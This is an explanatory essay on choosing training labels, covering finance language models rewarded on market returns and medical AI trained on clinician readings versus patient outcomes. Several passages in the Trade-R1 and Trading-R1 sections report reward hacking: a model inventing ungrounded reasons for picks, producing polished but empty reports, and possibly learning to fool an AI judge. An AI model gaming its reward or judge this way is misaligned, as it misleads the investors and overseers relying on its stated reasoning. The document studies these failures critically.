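Bailey, López de Prado and colleagues (2014) calculated that with five years of data, 45 independent attempts are enough for the best worthless strategy to show a Sharpe ratio of about 1. Its expected Sharpe ratio in the following year is zero. They called this backtest overfitting.

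Even a careful study can choose its best performer after seeing the results. Wang reports that a simple trend-following rule made more money than every language model, returning 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020. But it was the best of five simple rules, and another, which bought shares when they reached a 20-day high, lost 6.5% in 2026.

Reinforcement learning searches in a similar way, because each update reinforces whatever earned the most during the training period. If one group of shares did well in that period, a model can raise its reward by learning their names.

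### Replacing human feedback with stock prices

*FinGPT* (2023), an open-source project to build language models for finance, proposed replacing human feedback with stock prices. The model would read news about a company, and the later change in its share price would provide the reward. A second *FinGPT* paper (2023) pointed out that human feedback is expensive, while the market supplies "free annotations".

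Market returns give a much clearer training signal on the day an article is published than on the next trading day. *FinSMART* (2026) compared articles that a language model had classified as positive or negative. The shares' market-adjusted returns differed between the two groups by about 5 percentage points on the day of publication, but by only 0.3 points one trading day later. *FinSMART* therefore trains on same-day returns and tests on next-day returns. Training on same-day returns teaches a model to recognize news that moves prices, but an investor who reads the article afterwards has usually missed most of the move.

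A trading rule can look profitable if a backtest lets it trade on news before publication. Wang tested a rule that bought a share after good earnings news and bet against it after bad news. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by date alone, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When the backtest used each headline only after publication and traded at the next day's opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market had closed, which the first backtest had traded on at prices set before the news came out.

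### Trading-R1 and its failed forerunner

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write an investment report and choose among strong sell, sell, hold, buy and strong buy. Their first attempt, Trading-R0, had a reward based on the share's excess return:

- **Hold** earned a reward if the excess return stayed within a neutral band around zero, and a penalty outside it.
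- **A call in the right direction** earned more for a larger move, up to a cap, and for matching the strength of the call to the size of the move. The reward then subtracted a trading cost.
- **A call in the wrong direction** got a penalty that could be larger than the reward for an equally good call.

Suppose the neutral band is 1%, the cap is reached at 5%, the trading cost is 0.1 and wrong calls count 1.5 times as much as right ones. If a share beats the index by 3%, a buy of the right strength earns 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A sell earns −0.9 before the trading cost, and a hold earns −0.75. If the share beats the index by only 0.5%, a hold earns 0.5.

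Xiao and colleagues combined a reward for market returns with rewards for the report's format, and training became unstable. The model sometimes wrote reports with perfect headings and bullet points but nonsensical or missing analysis. For Trading-R1, they split the training into stages that taught the model to structure a report, then to use evidence, and finally to make the trading decision.

For the final model's reward, Xiao and colleagues replaced excess returns with the share's returns over 3, 7 and 15 days. They combined these returns, adjusted them for volatility and sorted the results into the five ratings, with "buy" or "strong buy" for the top 47%. A table then set the reward for each pairing of the model's rating with this label. The paper describes the returns as future ones, but its printed algorithm compares each day's smoothed price with the price 3, 7 and 15 days earlier.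 This may just be a mistake in the write-up, but if the training code did the same, the model was rewarded for describing a trend already present in its input.

The penalties also differ from their description. Xiao and colleagues say that wrongly optimistic calls receive larger penalties, but in their table the penalty is 2.25 for a "strong sell" before a strong rise and 2.00 for a "strong buy" before a strong fall. With the label frequencies they report, a model with no information would do best by always answering "buy", which would average −0.06, compared with −0.33 for always answering "hold".

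They tested the model on five large technology companies and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, from June to August 2024. These are the average returns across the six:

| Model | Average return |
|---|---|
| Qwen-4B, without the financial training | −1.1% |
| Trained on example reports only | 1.8% |
| Trained with reinforcement learning only | 1.5% |
| Trading-R1, trained with both | 5.0% |
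| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% |

Training clearly changed how the model traded, but the results don't compare it with buying and holding the shares. The S&P 500 rose by about 7% over those three months, while Trading-R1 made 3.3% trading SPY. An annualized Sharpe ratio measured over three months has a standard error of about 2, so Trading-R1's lead over GPT-4.1 on Apple, 1.80 to 1.24, is very weak evidence that it trades better.

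The test months also fell inside the period covered by the training data, January 2024 to May 2025. Xiao and colleagues left those months out of training, but the model still learned from news and prices that came after them. They made the 100,000 training examples from about 5,000 combinations of share and date, so the training set contained far fewer independent outcomes than examples.

The reward for evidence had a different weakness. It checked whether a claim came with text formatted as a quotation and a source, but not whether the claim was true. In a sample report on Microsoft, the model wrote that the 50-day average price had risen above the 200-day average, but it gave the 50-day average as $388.54 and the 200-day average as $411.72. A reader can see this error without waiting to see how the share price moves.

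### How Trade-R1 used a judge

*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from the similarly named Trading-R1, tried to make profit a better training signal by also grading the model's reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on Chinese financial news from July 2024 to June 2025. The model read each day's news 15 times, each time told to follow a different investment style, such as looking for high dividends or companies recovering from trouble. It then picked shares and explained its choices.

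The market reward, r, was the chosen portfolio's return over the next ten trading days minus trading costs and the return of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, and GRPO compared their rewards. Sun and colleagues then tested the model on Chinese and US shares from July to October 2025. Qwen3 was released before that period, so the model couldn't have memorized the prices. It had also never trained on US shares.

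They compared training on r alone with two rewards that added a judge. For each answer, a program collected the news passages that mentioned the chosen shares, and another language model, Doubao, gave three scores from 0 to 1:

1. Does the evidence support the reasoning?
2. Does the decision follow from the reasoning?
3. Does the decision fit the evidence?

The average of these is the grounding score, s. The fixed-effect reward adds it to the market reward:

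reward = r + 2s

The dynamic-effect reward uses it to scale the market reward up or down:

reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive, and r × (2 − s) otherwise

If returns are in percentage points, a gain or loss of 4 points gives these rewards:

| Market reward and grounding score | Fixed effect | Dynamic effect |
|---|---|---|
| +4, fully grounded (s = 1) | 6 | 6 |
| +4, ungrounded (s = 0) | 4 | 2 |
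| −4, fully grounded | −2 | −4 |
| −4, ungrounded | −4 | −8 |

The dynamic version treats gains and losses differently because a reward of r × s would shrink the penalty for a loss when the reasoning was bad, and remove it when the reasoning was ungrounded. When Sun and colleagues tried r × s, the average grounding score was 0.711 on profitable picks and 0.578 on losing ones. With the dynamic reward, it was 0.966 on losing picks.

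But this asymmetry also rewards gambling. Suppose a share is equally likely to beat the index by 4 points or trail it by 4, and the judge gives the reasoning a perfect score. The reward is then either +6 or -4, so the expected reward is +1 even though the expected excess return is zero. If the share could beat or trail the index by 10 points instead, the expected reward would be +2.5. When its reasoning scores well, the model can therefore raise its expected reward by choosing more volatile shares.

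### What the rewards did to returns and reasoning

These are the averages over five runs on Chinese shares. The hallucination rate measures unsupported claims, and lower is better:

| Chinese shares | Return | Sharpe ratio | Grounding score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI 300 index | 17.9% | 3.31 | | |
| Untrained model | 32.6% | 2.79 | 0.897 | 0.019 |
| Market reward only | 37.6% | 3.03 | 0.437 | 0.225 |
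| Fixed-effect reward | 39.4% | 3.07 | 0.956 | 0.004 |
| Dynamic-effect reward | 37.8% | 3.04 | 0.974 | 0.001 |

Training on the market reward alone raised the return by 5 points but cut the grounding score by half. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had learned which shares tended to win and was inventing reasons for choosing them. The results on US shares fit that explanation:

| US shares | Return | Sharpe ratio | Grounding score | Hallucination rate |
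|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | 10.4% | 2.42 | | |
| Untrained model | 16.9% | 2.18 | 0.774 | 0.069 |
| Market reward only | 12.6% | 1.71 | 0.659 | 0.141 |
| Fixed-effect reward | 11.4% | 1.47 | 0.758 | 0.092 |
| Dynamic-effect reward | 15.3% | 1.95 | 0.777 | 0.080 |

Sun and colleagues present the dynamic reward as the best compromise, with better results in an unfamiliar market. In the US, the model trained with it beat the other trained models but not the untrained one. Its return had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across runs. With five runs each, its lead of 2.7 points over the market-only model is about 1.4 standard errors, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

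The five runs all used the same four months of prices, so their spread doesn't show how the models would do in a different market. Over four months, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 1.7, far more than the difference between any two models in the Chinese market. Portfolios with similar stocks will have some of the same chance gains and losses, which makes comparing them somewhat easier, but four months is still a very short period.

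The index had a higher Sharpe ratio than every trained model in both countries. In China, an investor who borrowed to invest 2.1 times their own money in the index would have made about the same return as the market-only model, before interest. Their largest loss from a peak would have been about 9%, compared with 10.9% for the model. The model's higher return is therefore not clear evidence of better stock picking.

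Subtracting the index doesn't solve this problem. A share that usually moves twice as much as the market will beat the index whenever the market rises, and the Chinese market rose strongly during the test. GRPO's comparison of answers within a group doesn't solve it either, though Sun and colleagues argue that it removes the market's trend. It removes only what the eight answers have in common, so an answer that picks riskier shares still looks better in a rising market. Wang found that market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return in a typical run.

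### Can a judge separate skill from luck?

Sun and colleagues argue mathematically that the dynamic reward reduces noise. They split a return into a part due to sound reasoning and a random part. When a profitable answer has a grounding score of zero, they halve the reward, which reduces the variance of its random part to a quarter of what it was.

Multiplying a reward by 0.5 halves the contribution of skill as well as luck. If skill contributes 1 point and luck has a standard deviation of 10, their ratio is 0.1. After halving, they are 0.5 and 5, and the ratio is still 0.1. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so scaling all the rewards in a group by the same factor has no effect on training.

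The judge can help only if it gives higher scores to answers with more merit, so that good answers count for more and lucky ones for less. Scores unrelated to merit would make the training signal worse. For example, if a judge randomly multiplied half the rewards by 0.5 and half by 1.5, the average contribution of skill would stay the same, but the variance of the luck would rise by 25%.

The Chinese results give little evidence that a higher grounding score means better trading. The model trained with the dynamic reward scored 0.974, more than double the market-only model's 0.437, but their returns were almost identical. Among untrained models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a much higher grounding score than DeepSeek-R1 (0.82 versus 0.58) but earned less (22.9% versus 26.8%).

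One experiment shows that a bad judge can lower returns. When Doubao had to read all the day's news instead of selected passages, the trained model returned only 26.5% in China, less than the untrained model. This fits the idea that noisy scores make the reward noisier.

The improvement in reasoning also calls for some caution, because the two combined rewards trained the model to raise the same kind of score that the tables report. On US shares, the dynamic reward barely changed the grounding score, and the hallucination rate was slightly higher than the untrained model's. Sun and colleagues say longer training might also teach the model to fool the judge.

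Grounding is still useful even if it doesn't raise returns, because an investor can check a recommendation based on real news and ignore it if the news has changed. The market-only model's explanations would have misled an investor about why it chose a share.

### A longer gap between training and testing

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that training on returns can teach something lasting. The training outcomes ended in December 2023, and the tests began in May 2025. The models could look up prices, indicators and news from before each decision date, then forecast a share's return over a period of one to 126 trading days.

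A forecast in the wrong direction scored zero. One in the right direction scored up to 100, depending on how close its size was to the actual move. For a share that rose 5%, a forecast of 3% scored 75 and a forecast of 0.5% scored 18. The models first learned from example forecasts, which another model had written with access to the answers, and then from reinforcement learning with this score as the reward:

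| Model | Before training | After examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 24.0 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| 30 billion parameters | 27.4 | 46.3 | 54.7 |

A simple rule that extrapolates recent trends scored 42.0. But about four-fifths of the models' gains came from forecasting moves of the right size, which the scoring rule rewards too heavily. Suppose a share has a 60% chance of rising 5% and a 40% chance of falling 5%. Its expected return is 1%, but forecasting 1% scores an average of 20 points, while forecasting 5% scores 60. A good estimate of the expected return should be much smaller than most actual moves, yet Guo and colleagues count small forecasts as a weakness of untrained models.

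The test questions were also unusually predictable. Guo and colleagues kept only those where the evidence available at the time supported what later happened, which removes many cases of bad luck. In the last test period, 130 of 412 questions met this standard. On all 412, the larger model scored 35.2, the trend rule 28.3 and the smaller model 25.9. For comparison, when they shuffled the smaller model's forecasts between questions in the main test, the shuffled forecasts got the direction right about half the time and still scored 28.3.

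The larger model's lead of almost 7 points over the trend rule is therefore the most convincing result. It suggests the model learned something about individual shares that still applied more than two years later. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could profit from it after trading costs.

### Live trading in 2026

The largest live record is in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026). In February and March, one language model made the decisions for 3,505 accounts trading cryptocurrency tokens with their owners' money. After 21 days, 16.2% of the accounts had made a profit. Conditions were unusually harsh because each trade cost 2.3% in fees and the contest regularly eliminated the weakest token.

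From June to August, a second group of agents traded cryptocurrency futures, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Over four days in August, they made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. That sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, so it may overstate how well ordinary traders do. The group of agents would have lost money even without fees.

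Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*, report a much better result. Their simulated account gained 34.5% from 11 March to 28 August, while SPY gained 14.4%. But the account used fixed rules in place of the language models, so its return is weak evidence of the models' judgement. It also had a larger maximum loss than SPY, and the record covers less than six months.

These systems prompted general-purpose models rather than training them on market returns. Their results suggest that a capable model doesn't automatically have an advantage in trading, but they can't show whether training on returns would give it one. A live test of a model like Guo and colleagues' would be more informative, though detecting a modest advantage from profits alone would still take years.

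### What can people add?

*Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on a live contest with simulated accounts in which models that were good at explaining finance often struggled to trade profitably. Xiao and colleagues similarly point out that a strong business can still be a bad short-term investment. Ratings of an investment report are therefore most useful for judging its facts and logic.

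*PandaAI* (2026) combines human and market feedback by training a reward model on users' choices between answers, then adding feedback from simulated trades. *Alpha-R1* (2025) replaces human preferences with backtest results and, like Trade-R1, has a language model judge the reasoning. Like the forecasting experiments, Trade-R1 and Trading-R1 don't include a comparison with a matching model trained on experts' ratings.

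People can also decide how much risk to take, which is hard to learn from a year of profits. In Barton and colleagues' second group, the typical agent borrowed as heavily for the most volatile assets as for the least volatile. In the first group, owners who wrote specific numerical instructions made a profit 4.2 times as often as the typical owner, though they may have been more experienced traders.

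Wang tested the effect of instructions more directly by running the same model with and without a rule to keep 30% of the portfolio in cash when markets looked uncertain. The rule reduced the share of money in stocks by 30.3 points and the largest loss by 9.4 points. It lowered the model's risk but didn't improve its choice of stocks.

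## When is a patient's outcome a better label than a doctor's verdict?

Anyone can look up a share's price on a given day. Health has no equivalent record, so developers of medical AI have to decide what counts as the truth. The answer attached to each training example is called a label, and medical datasets use the term "ground truth" for three different kinds:

| Label | Example for a shadow on the lung | How it can mislead |
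|---|---|---|
| A clinician's reading | A radiologist calls the shadow harmless | The radiologist may be wrong, and colleagues may make the same mistake |
| A recorded event | A diagnosis of lung cancer appears in the patient's bills | It appears only if somebody tests the patient and enters the result |
| The patient's later health or own report | The patient dies of lung cancer, or reports being short of breath | It can take years, and it also depends on treatment and luck |

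A clinician's reading is like a preference rating because it is an opinion given before anyone knows the result. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* argues that a model trained on these readings can't exceed clinicians' current performance. That is slightly too strong, because a model that learns from many doctors can outperform a typical doctor, though it will still learn the errors the doctors share.

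### How often do clinicians agree?

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well language models answer health questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a written criterion. Most cases had two physicians, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

The physicians' rate of disagreement is worse than it sounds because they said "yes" 77% of the time. Two people who said "yes" at random that often would disagree in about 35% of cases, and the physicians disagreed almost two-thirds as often.

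Finding better physicians wouldn't reduce disagreement much. Differences in how strict they were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and leaving out the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Clearer questions might help a little. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguous as when nothing was uncertain, but they were no higher than usual when medicine had no clear answer. Even missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

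Borgohain and Mariathas also cite figures from other fields. Pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% agreement, falling to 48% for borderline abnormal cells. Radiologists disagree about 30–40% of the time. For major depression, agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Even a large panel can't supply knowledge that none of its members has. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a test on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians diagnosed 22% correctly without references and 36% when they could consult textbooks and the internet. Microsoft's AI system got 83% right. On more typical emergency cases, physicians got 47% right and the system got 80%.

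If those physicians had labelled the hard cases for training, almost two-thirds of their labels would have been wrong. They would probably do better as raters, because recognizing a correct diagnosis is easier than coming up with it. They were also generalists, and a hospital would normally send such patients to specialists. The cases were simulations, and as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, the test didn't establish what would happen to patients.

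### Training on pain instead of radiologists' grades

The clearest example of replacing a clinician's reading is a 2021 study of osteoarthritis, a disease that damages the joints. Radiologists grade its severity in a knee X-ray from 0 to 4, on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside the knee that the grade misses.

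To find out, the researchers trained a neural network to predict pain from the X-ray alone. Patients had reported the pain in each knee in a survey scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores for worse pain. The researchers trained the network on 25,049 examples, each pairing an X-ray of both knees with the pain score for one of them, and tested it on 11,320 examples from different patients.

The researchers trained the network to minimize the squared error in its predicted pain score, plus a weighted sum of squared errors on 19 features that radiologists had recorded, including the usual grade. These readings helped the network learn which parts of an X-ray matter medically. But the researchers chose the weight and the final version of the network by how well the network predicted pain.

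They then measured how much of the racial gap in pain remained after accounting for the severity of the disease:

| | No measure of severity | Radiologists' grade | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Black and other patients, in points | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Share of the gap accounted for | | 9% | 43% |
| Share of all variation in pain accounted for (R²) | | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The network also accounted for 32% of the gap between income groups, compared with 16% for the grade, and 30% of the gap between education groups, compared with 8% for the grade.

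A measure can explain much of the racial gap in pain and still predict an individual's pain poorly, because pain varies widely within each group. The overall standard deviation is 16.2 points, and the difference between Black and other patients makes up only about 6% of the total variation. This is how the share of the gap explained could rise so much while R² rose only from 0.10 to 0.16.

Several checks count against the possibility that the network inferred patients' race from their X-rays and predicted more pain for Black patients. The network's predictions were still related to pain after the researchers controlled for race, and they were more accurate than the grade within racial groups. The researchers also trained a version without any Black patients, which had almost no chance to learn a link between being Black and pain. That version still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap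 as the grade did, though versions trained on equally large but diverse groups averaged 4.9 times as much.

*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* describes the network as having eliminated racial disparities in X-ray assessment. This overstates the result, since 6.1 points of the 10.6-point gap remained. Some of that may come from causes outside the knee, and some from damage that an X-ray doesn't show.

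Patients reported their pain at the time of the X-ray, so the researchers didn't have to wait for an outcome. The main change was that the person living with the pain judged the knee, instead of a radiologist looking at an image. This also brings the label closer to the outcome that treatment is supposed to improve. Among patients with the same pain at the start, those whose predicted pain was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits.

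The choice of label could affect who gets surgery. If doctors considered patients for a knee replacement when they had both severe pain and severe visible disease, measuring disease with the network would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The researchers call this analysis speculative. They didn't test whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery, and they couldn't determine which features of the knee the network was using.

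Pain is a sensible label here because relieving it is the purpose of treatment. It would be a poor label for a system that looks for early lung cancer, which often causes no pain.

### When spending stands in for illness

An accurately recorded outcome can still be the wrong one to train on. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

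The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. It didn't use race. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the programme, and those in the top 45% were referred to their doctor, who could enrol them.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later costs and health. The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the highest-scoring 5%, for example, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8.

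The health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate prediction of spending therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are. The paper suggests several causes for the spending gap, including poorer access to transport, less trust in doctors and discrimination.

More data wouldn't have fixed this, and neither would a proper scoring rule, because the software would still have been predicting spending.

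Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which no software can know in advance, so a more realistic test is to train new models on different labels. These are the results for the highest-scoring 3% of patients:

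| Label used in training | Share who were Black | Share of everyone's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the label almost doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money. The paper suggests another option, predicting only the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, which good care might prevent.

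Doctors did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, barely more than the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. In this case, a better label would have helped much more than a doctor's review of the software's choices.

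### Who gets a diagnosis on record?

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label because it relies on recorded diagnoses, which depend partly on who is ill and partly on who seeks care. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warn that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, and that algorithms can reproduce and even magnify the errors.

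Suppose 10% of the people in each of two towns have heart failure. In the first town, 80% of those patients see a doctor who records the diagnosis, and in the second only 50% do. The records will show heart failure in 8% of people in the first town and 5% in the second. A model trained on these records will predict less heart failure in the second town. If the health service uses the model to decide where to send more heart specialists, it will send them to the first town, where they will find more of the undiagnosed patients and widen the gap in the records.

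Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024), in *Bias in medical AI*, describe how gaps in medical records can affect patients with low incomes. These patients get fewer diagnostic tests for some diseases, and they more often use several hospitals whose records may not be linked. An algorithm that assigns emergency beds might treat a missing code for heart failure as evidence that the patient never had it, even though another hospital has the record. The patient then gets a lower risk score and may wait longer for a bed.

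Measurements of the body can help check a recorded diagnosis. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score, so their conclusion doesn't rest only on diagnosis codes. But laboratory results have gaps too, because hospitals have them only for the patients they tested.

### Can a model predict death by watching doctors?

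Death is one of the most reliable outcomes to record because it doesn't depend on a doctor's interpretation or on whether the patient sought care. But a model trained to predict death can still get much of its information from doctors' opinions.

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021), Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues trained models on 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The models used basic details available at admission and the list of charges from the first day. The charges showed which tests and drugs a patient had received, but not the test results.

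The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models reached 0.89 for death in hospital, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full medical records. They scored 0.71 for readmission within 30 days, compared with 0.77, and 0.82 for long stays, compared with 0.86.

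The comparison isn't exact because the published model covered only two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data, while the billing models might have had half an hour of data for a patient admitted just before midnight. That makes the billing models' performance more impressive.

The models did well because doctors' actions reveal what they suspect. A doctor who thinks a patient may be having a heart attack orders a test for troponin, a protein that the damaged heart releases. The charge for the test raises the model's estimate of the risk. If the result is normal, the doctor may rule out a heart attack, but the model's estimate stays high. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite a similar pattern in white blood cell counts. Patients who had a normal count on a test taken at an unusual time had lower three-year survival, on average, than patients with an abnormal count.

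Such a model could still help a hospital plan its beds, but it gives doctors little new information. The paper proposes that models meant to guide doctors should first beat the accuracy possible from billing data. It also recommends showing that the improvement comes from information such as raw images rather than a record of what doctors did.

### Cancer models trained on what happened years later

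Some newer medical systems are trained on images labeled with what later happened to the patients. In July 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized ArteraAI Prostate, which estimates the risk that prostate cancer will spread to distant parts of the body or kill the patient within ten years. The authorization created a new regulatory category for software that predicts a cancer's course from digital images.

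The developers avoided a ten-year wait by using biopsy slides from clinical trials and studies that had already recorded patients' outcomes. According to the FDA's decision summary, the training data included 1,133 cases in which the cancer spread and 931 deaths from prostate cancer. This is similar to training a forecaster on past events, except that a biopsy slide can't contain information from after the biopsy.

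Although the label is an outcome, the input still depends on a pathologist's reading. The pathologist has to confirm that the patient has cancer, then choose the slide with the highest Gleason score, a grade based on how abnormal the tissue looks.

The FDA reviewed a validation study of 886 US patients. These are the estimated ten-year risks that the cancer would spread:

| Software's category | All patients | African American patients | Other patients |
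|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 28.1% | 35.6% | 27.4% |
| Low risk | 3.3% | 9.0% | 2.9% |
| All categories | 8.1% | 13.5% | 7.7% |

The software clearly separated patients by risk. But African American patients in its low-risk category had a higher estimated risk than the average patient in the study. Only 72 African American patients took part, and a 13.5% risk is about ten of them, so the 9.0% figure could be based on only a few cases. Training on real outcomes doesn't guarantee that a score means the same thing for every group, and checking this requires enough patients from each.

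Another drawback of ten-year outcomes is that they may reflect treatments different from today's. Many of the patients were diagnosed a decade or more ago, and the treatments they received affected whether their cancer spread.

Two months before the prostate decision, the FDA authorized software from the company Clairity that predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a routine mammogram. It is for women who aren't known to have breast cancer when scanned. A radiologist can say whether a mammogram shows a suspicious lump today, but not whether cancer will appear in four years.

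Even a five-year outcome needs careful definition. A woman who moves away after two years without a diagnosis shouldn't count as cancer-free for five. If another woman's cancer is found in year six, it may have started in year four. In both cases, the data show only a range of times in which the disease could have begun, which statisticians call censoring. The FDA requires developers of this type of software to adjust for censoring and to justify how they decided who had developed the disease. They also have to compare predicted with observed risks, including in different groups of patients, and keep monitoring the software after launch.

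More of these tools have followed. Artera (2026) announced in May that the FDA had cleared ArteraAI Breast, which uses biopsy images and clinical information to sort patients with one common type of early breast cancer into low and high risk of spread. The company's prostate and breast tests also have the CE marks needed for sale in Europe. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center has issued its first patient score from Clairity's software, according to AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC*. WashU's *AI-based breast cancer risk technology receives FDA Breakthrough Device designation* describes a rival five-year risk model, Prognosia Breast. Breakthrough designation gives a product priority in the FDA's process but doesn't authorize its sale.

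Regulators have therefore accepted long-term outcomes for judging image software, but their decisions don't show that patients live longer when doctors use the software. In its summary for ArteraAI Prostate, the FDA says only that the software may help reduce overtreatment and undertreatment, and the main validation study compared the outcomes of patients in different risk categories.

### Do medical language models still learn from physicians' ratings?

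HealthBench shows that physicians' opinions are still an important standard for judging medical language models. But it tests finished models, so it isn't evidence that companies train them mainly on physicians' ratings. General-purpose models such as DeepSeek's R1 were trained with both automatic checks and learned preferences, and a medical model could be trained the same way.

A HealthBench grader could easily become a training signal. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded answers, it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. A developer who rewarded a model for high grades would be training it on a prediction of physicians' opinions, as RLHF does with a reward model. This would be cheaper than paying physicians to grade, but the grades would still contain the errors physicians share.

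Outcome labels are much harder to get for a chatbot than for a biopsy slide. More than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health questions, according to figures that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, but a conversation usually ends before anyone knows whether the advice helped. Linking the conversation to the person's medical records would require their permission, and the records would have the gaps described above.

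Published cases with a known diagnosis, like those in Microsoft's test, offer a partial alternative. A program could compare a model's diagnosis with the published one and immediately reward a match. This would work for medical questions with a known correct answer, but it wouldn't teach a model whether to recommend an operation to a patient who might do just as well without one.

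## What if the outcome is seen only for the decision that was taken?

We can use an election result to score every forecast of it, including forecasts nobody acted on. A small investor who buys one share can look up the returns of all the others. But a doctor who prescribes a drug never sees how the same patient would have done without it, and a patient who goes home without a test may never get a diagnosis. In medical cases like these, waiting doesn't reveal every outcome needed for training.

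A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened after a different decision, which nobody can observe for an individual patient. Selective labels are outcomes recorded only when somebody made a particular decision, such as ordering a test. An untested patient either has a blocked artery or doesn't, but the records don't show which. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives bail, loans and hiring as other examples. A bank finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan.

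### What a model learns from tested patients

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at an emergency department with identical medical records. Some look pale and sweaty, which the doctor notices but nobody writes down. The doctor mostly tests those patients:

| | Patients | Blocked arteries | Tested | Blockages found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look ill | 200 | 60 | 180 | 54 |
| Look well | 800 | 20 | 40 | 1 |
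| Total | 1,000 | 80 | 220 | 55 |

A model trained on the test results will learn that these patients have a 25% chance of a blockage (55/220). The true figure is 8% overall and 3.2% among the 780 untested patients. Applying the model's 25% to the untested patients would suggest that the doctor missed 195 blockages, but the real number is 25. Counting untested patients as healthy gives an overall rate of 5.5%, which is too low.

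Checking the model on new test results wouldn't expose the error, because about 25% of those tests would also find a blockage. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that medical statisticians have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. This bias can distort estimates of a test's accuracy when only selected patients get the definitive examination.

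### Do doctors test the right patients for heart attacks?

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) faced this problem when they studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked hospital between 2010 and 2015. The definitive test for a blocked heart artery is catheterization, in which a cardiologist guides an instrument into the arteries and looks for the blockage on an X-ray. It costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause a stroke or kidney failure. A stress test, which monitors the heart during exercise, is cheaper and safer but less conclusive.

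Doctors ordered one of these tests after 2.9% of visits. The researchers counted a test as positive if the patient then got a stent or bypass surgery, which happened after 14.6% of tests. They trained a model to predict positive tests from 16,405 variables available at the start of the visit, including past diagnoses, laboratory results and the main symptom. They then applied the model to patients left out of the training data.

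These are the costs of testing for each year of life it saved:

| Tested patients, by predicted risk | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $1,352,466 |
| Second-lowest fifth | $318,603 |
| Highest fifth | $46,017 |
| Everyone tested | $89,714 |

Testing looks worthwhile on average, but 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per life-year, a common limit for cost-effectiveness. Selective labels don't affect this finding of over-testing, because every patient in the comparison had a test result.

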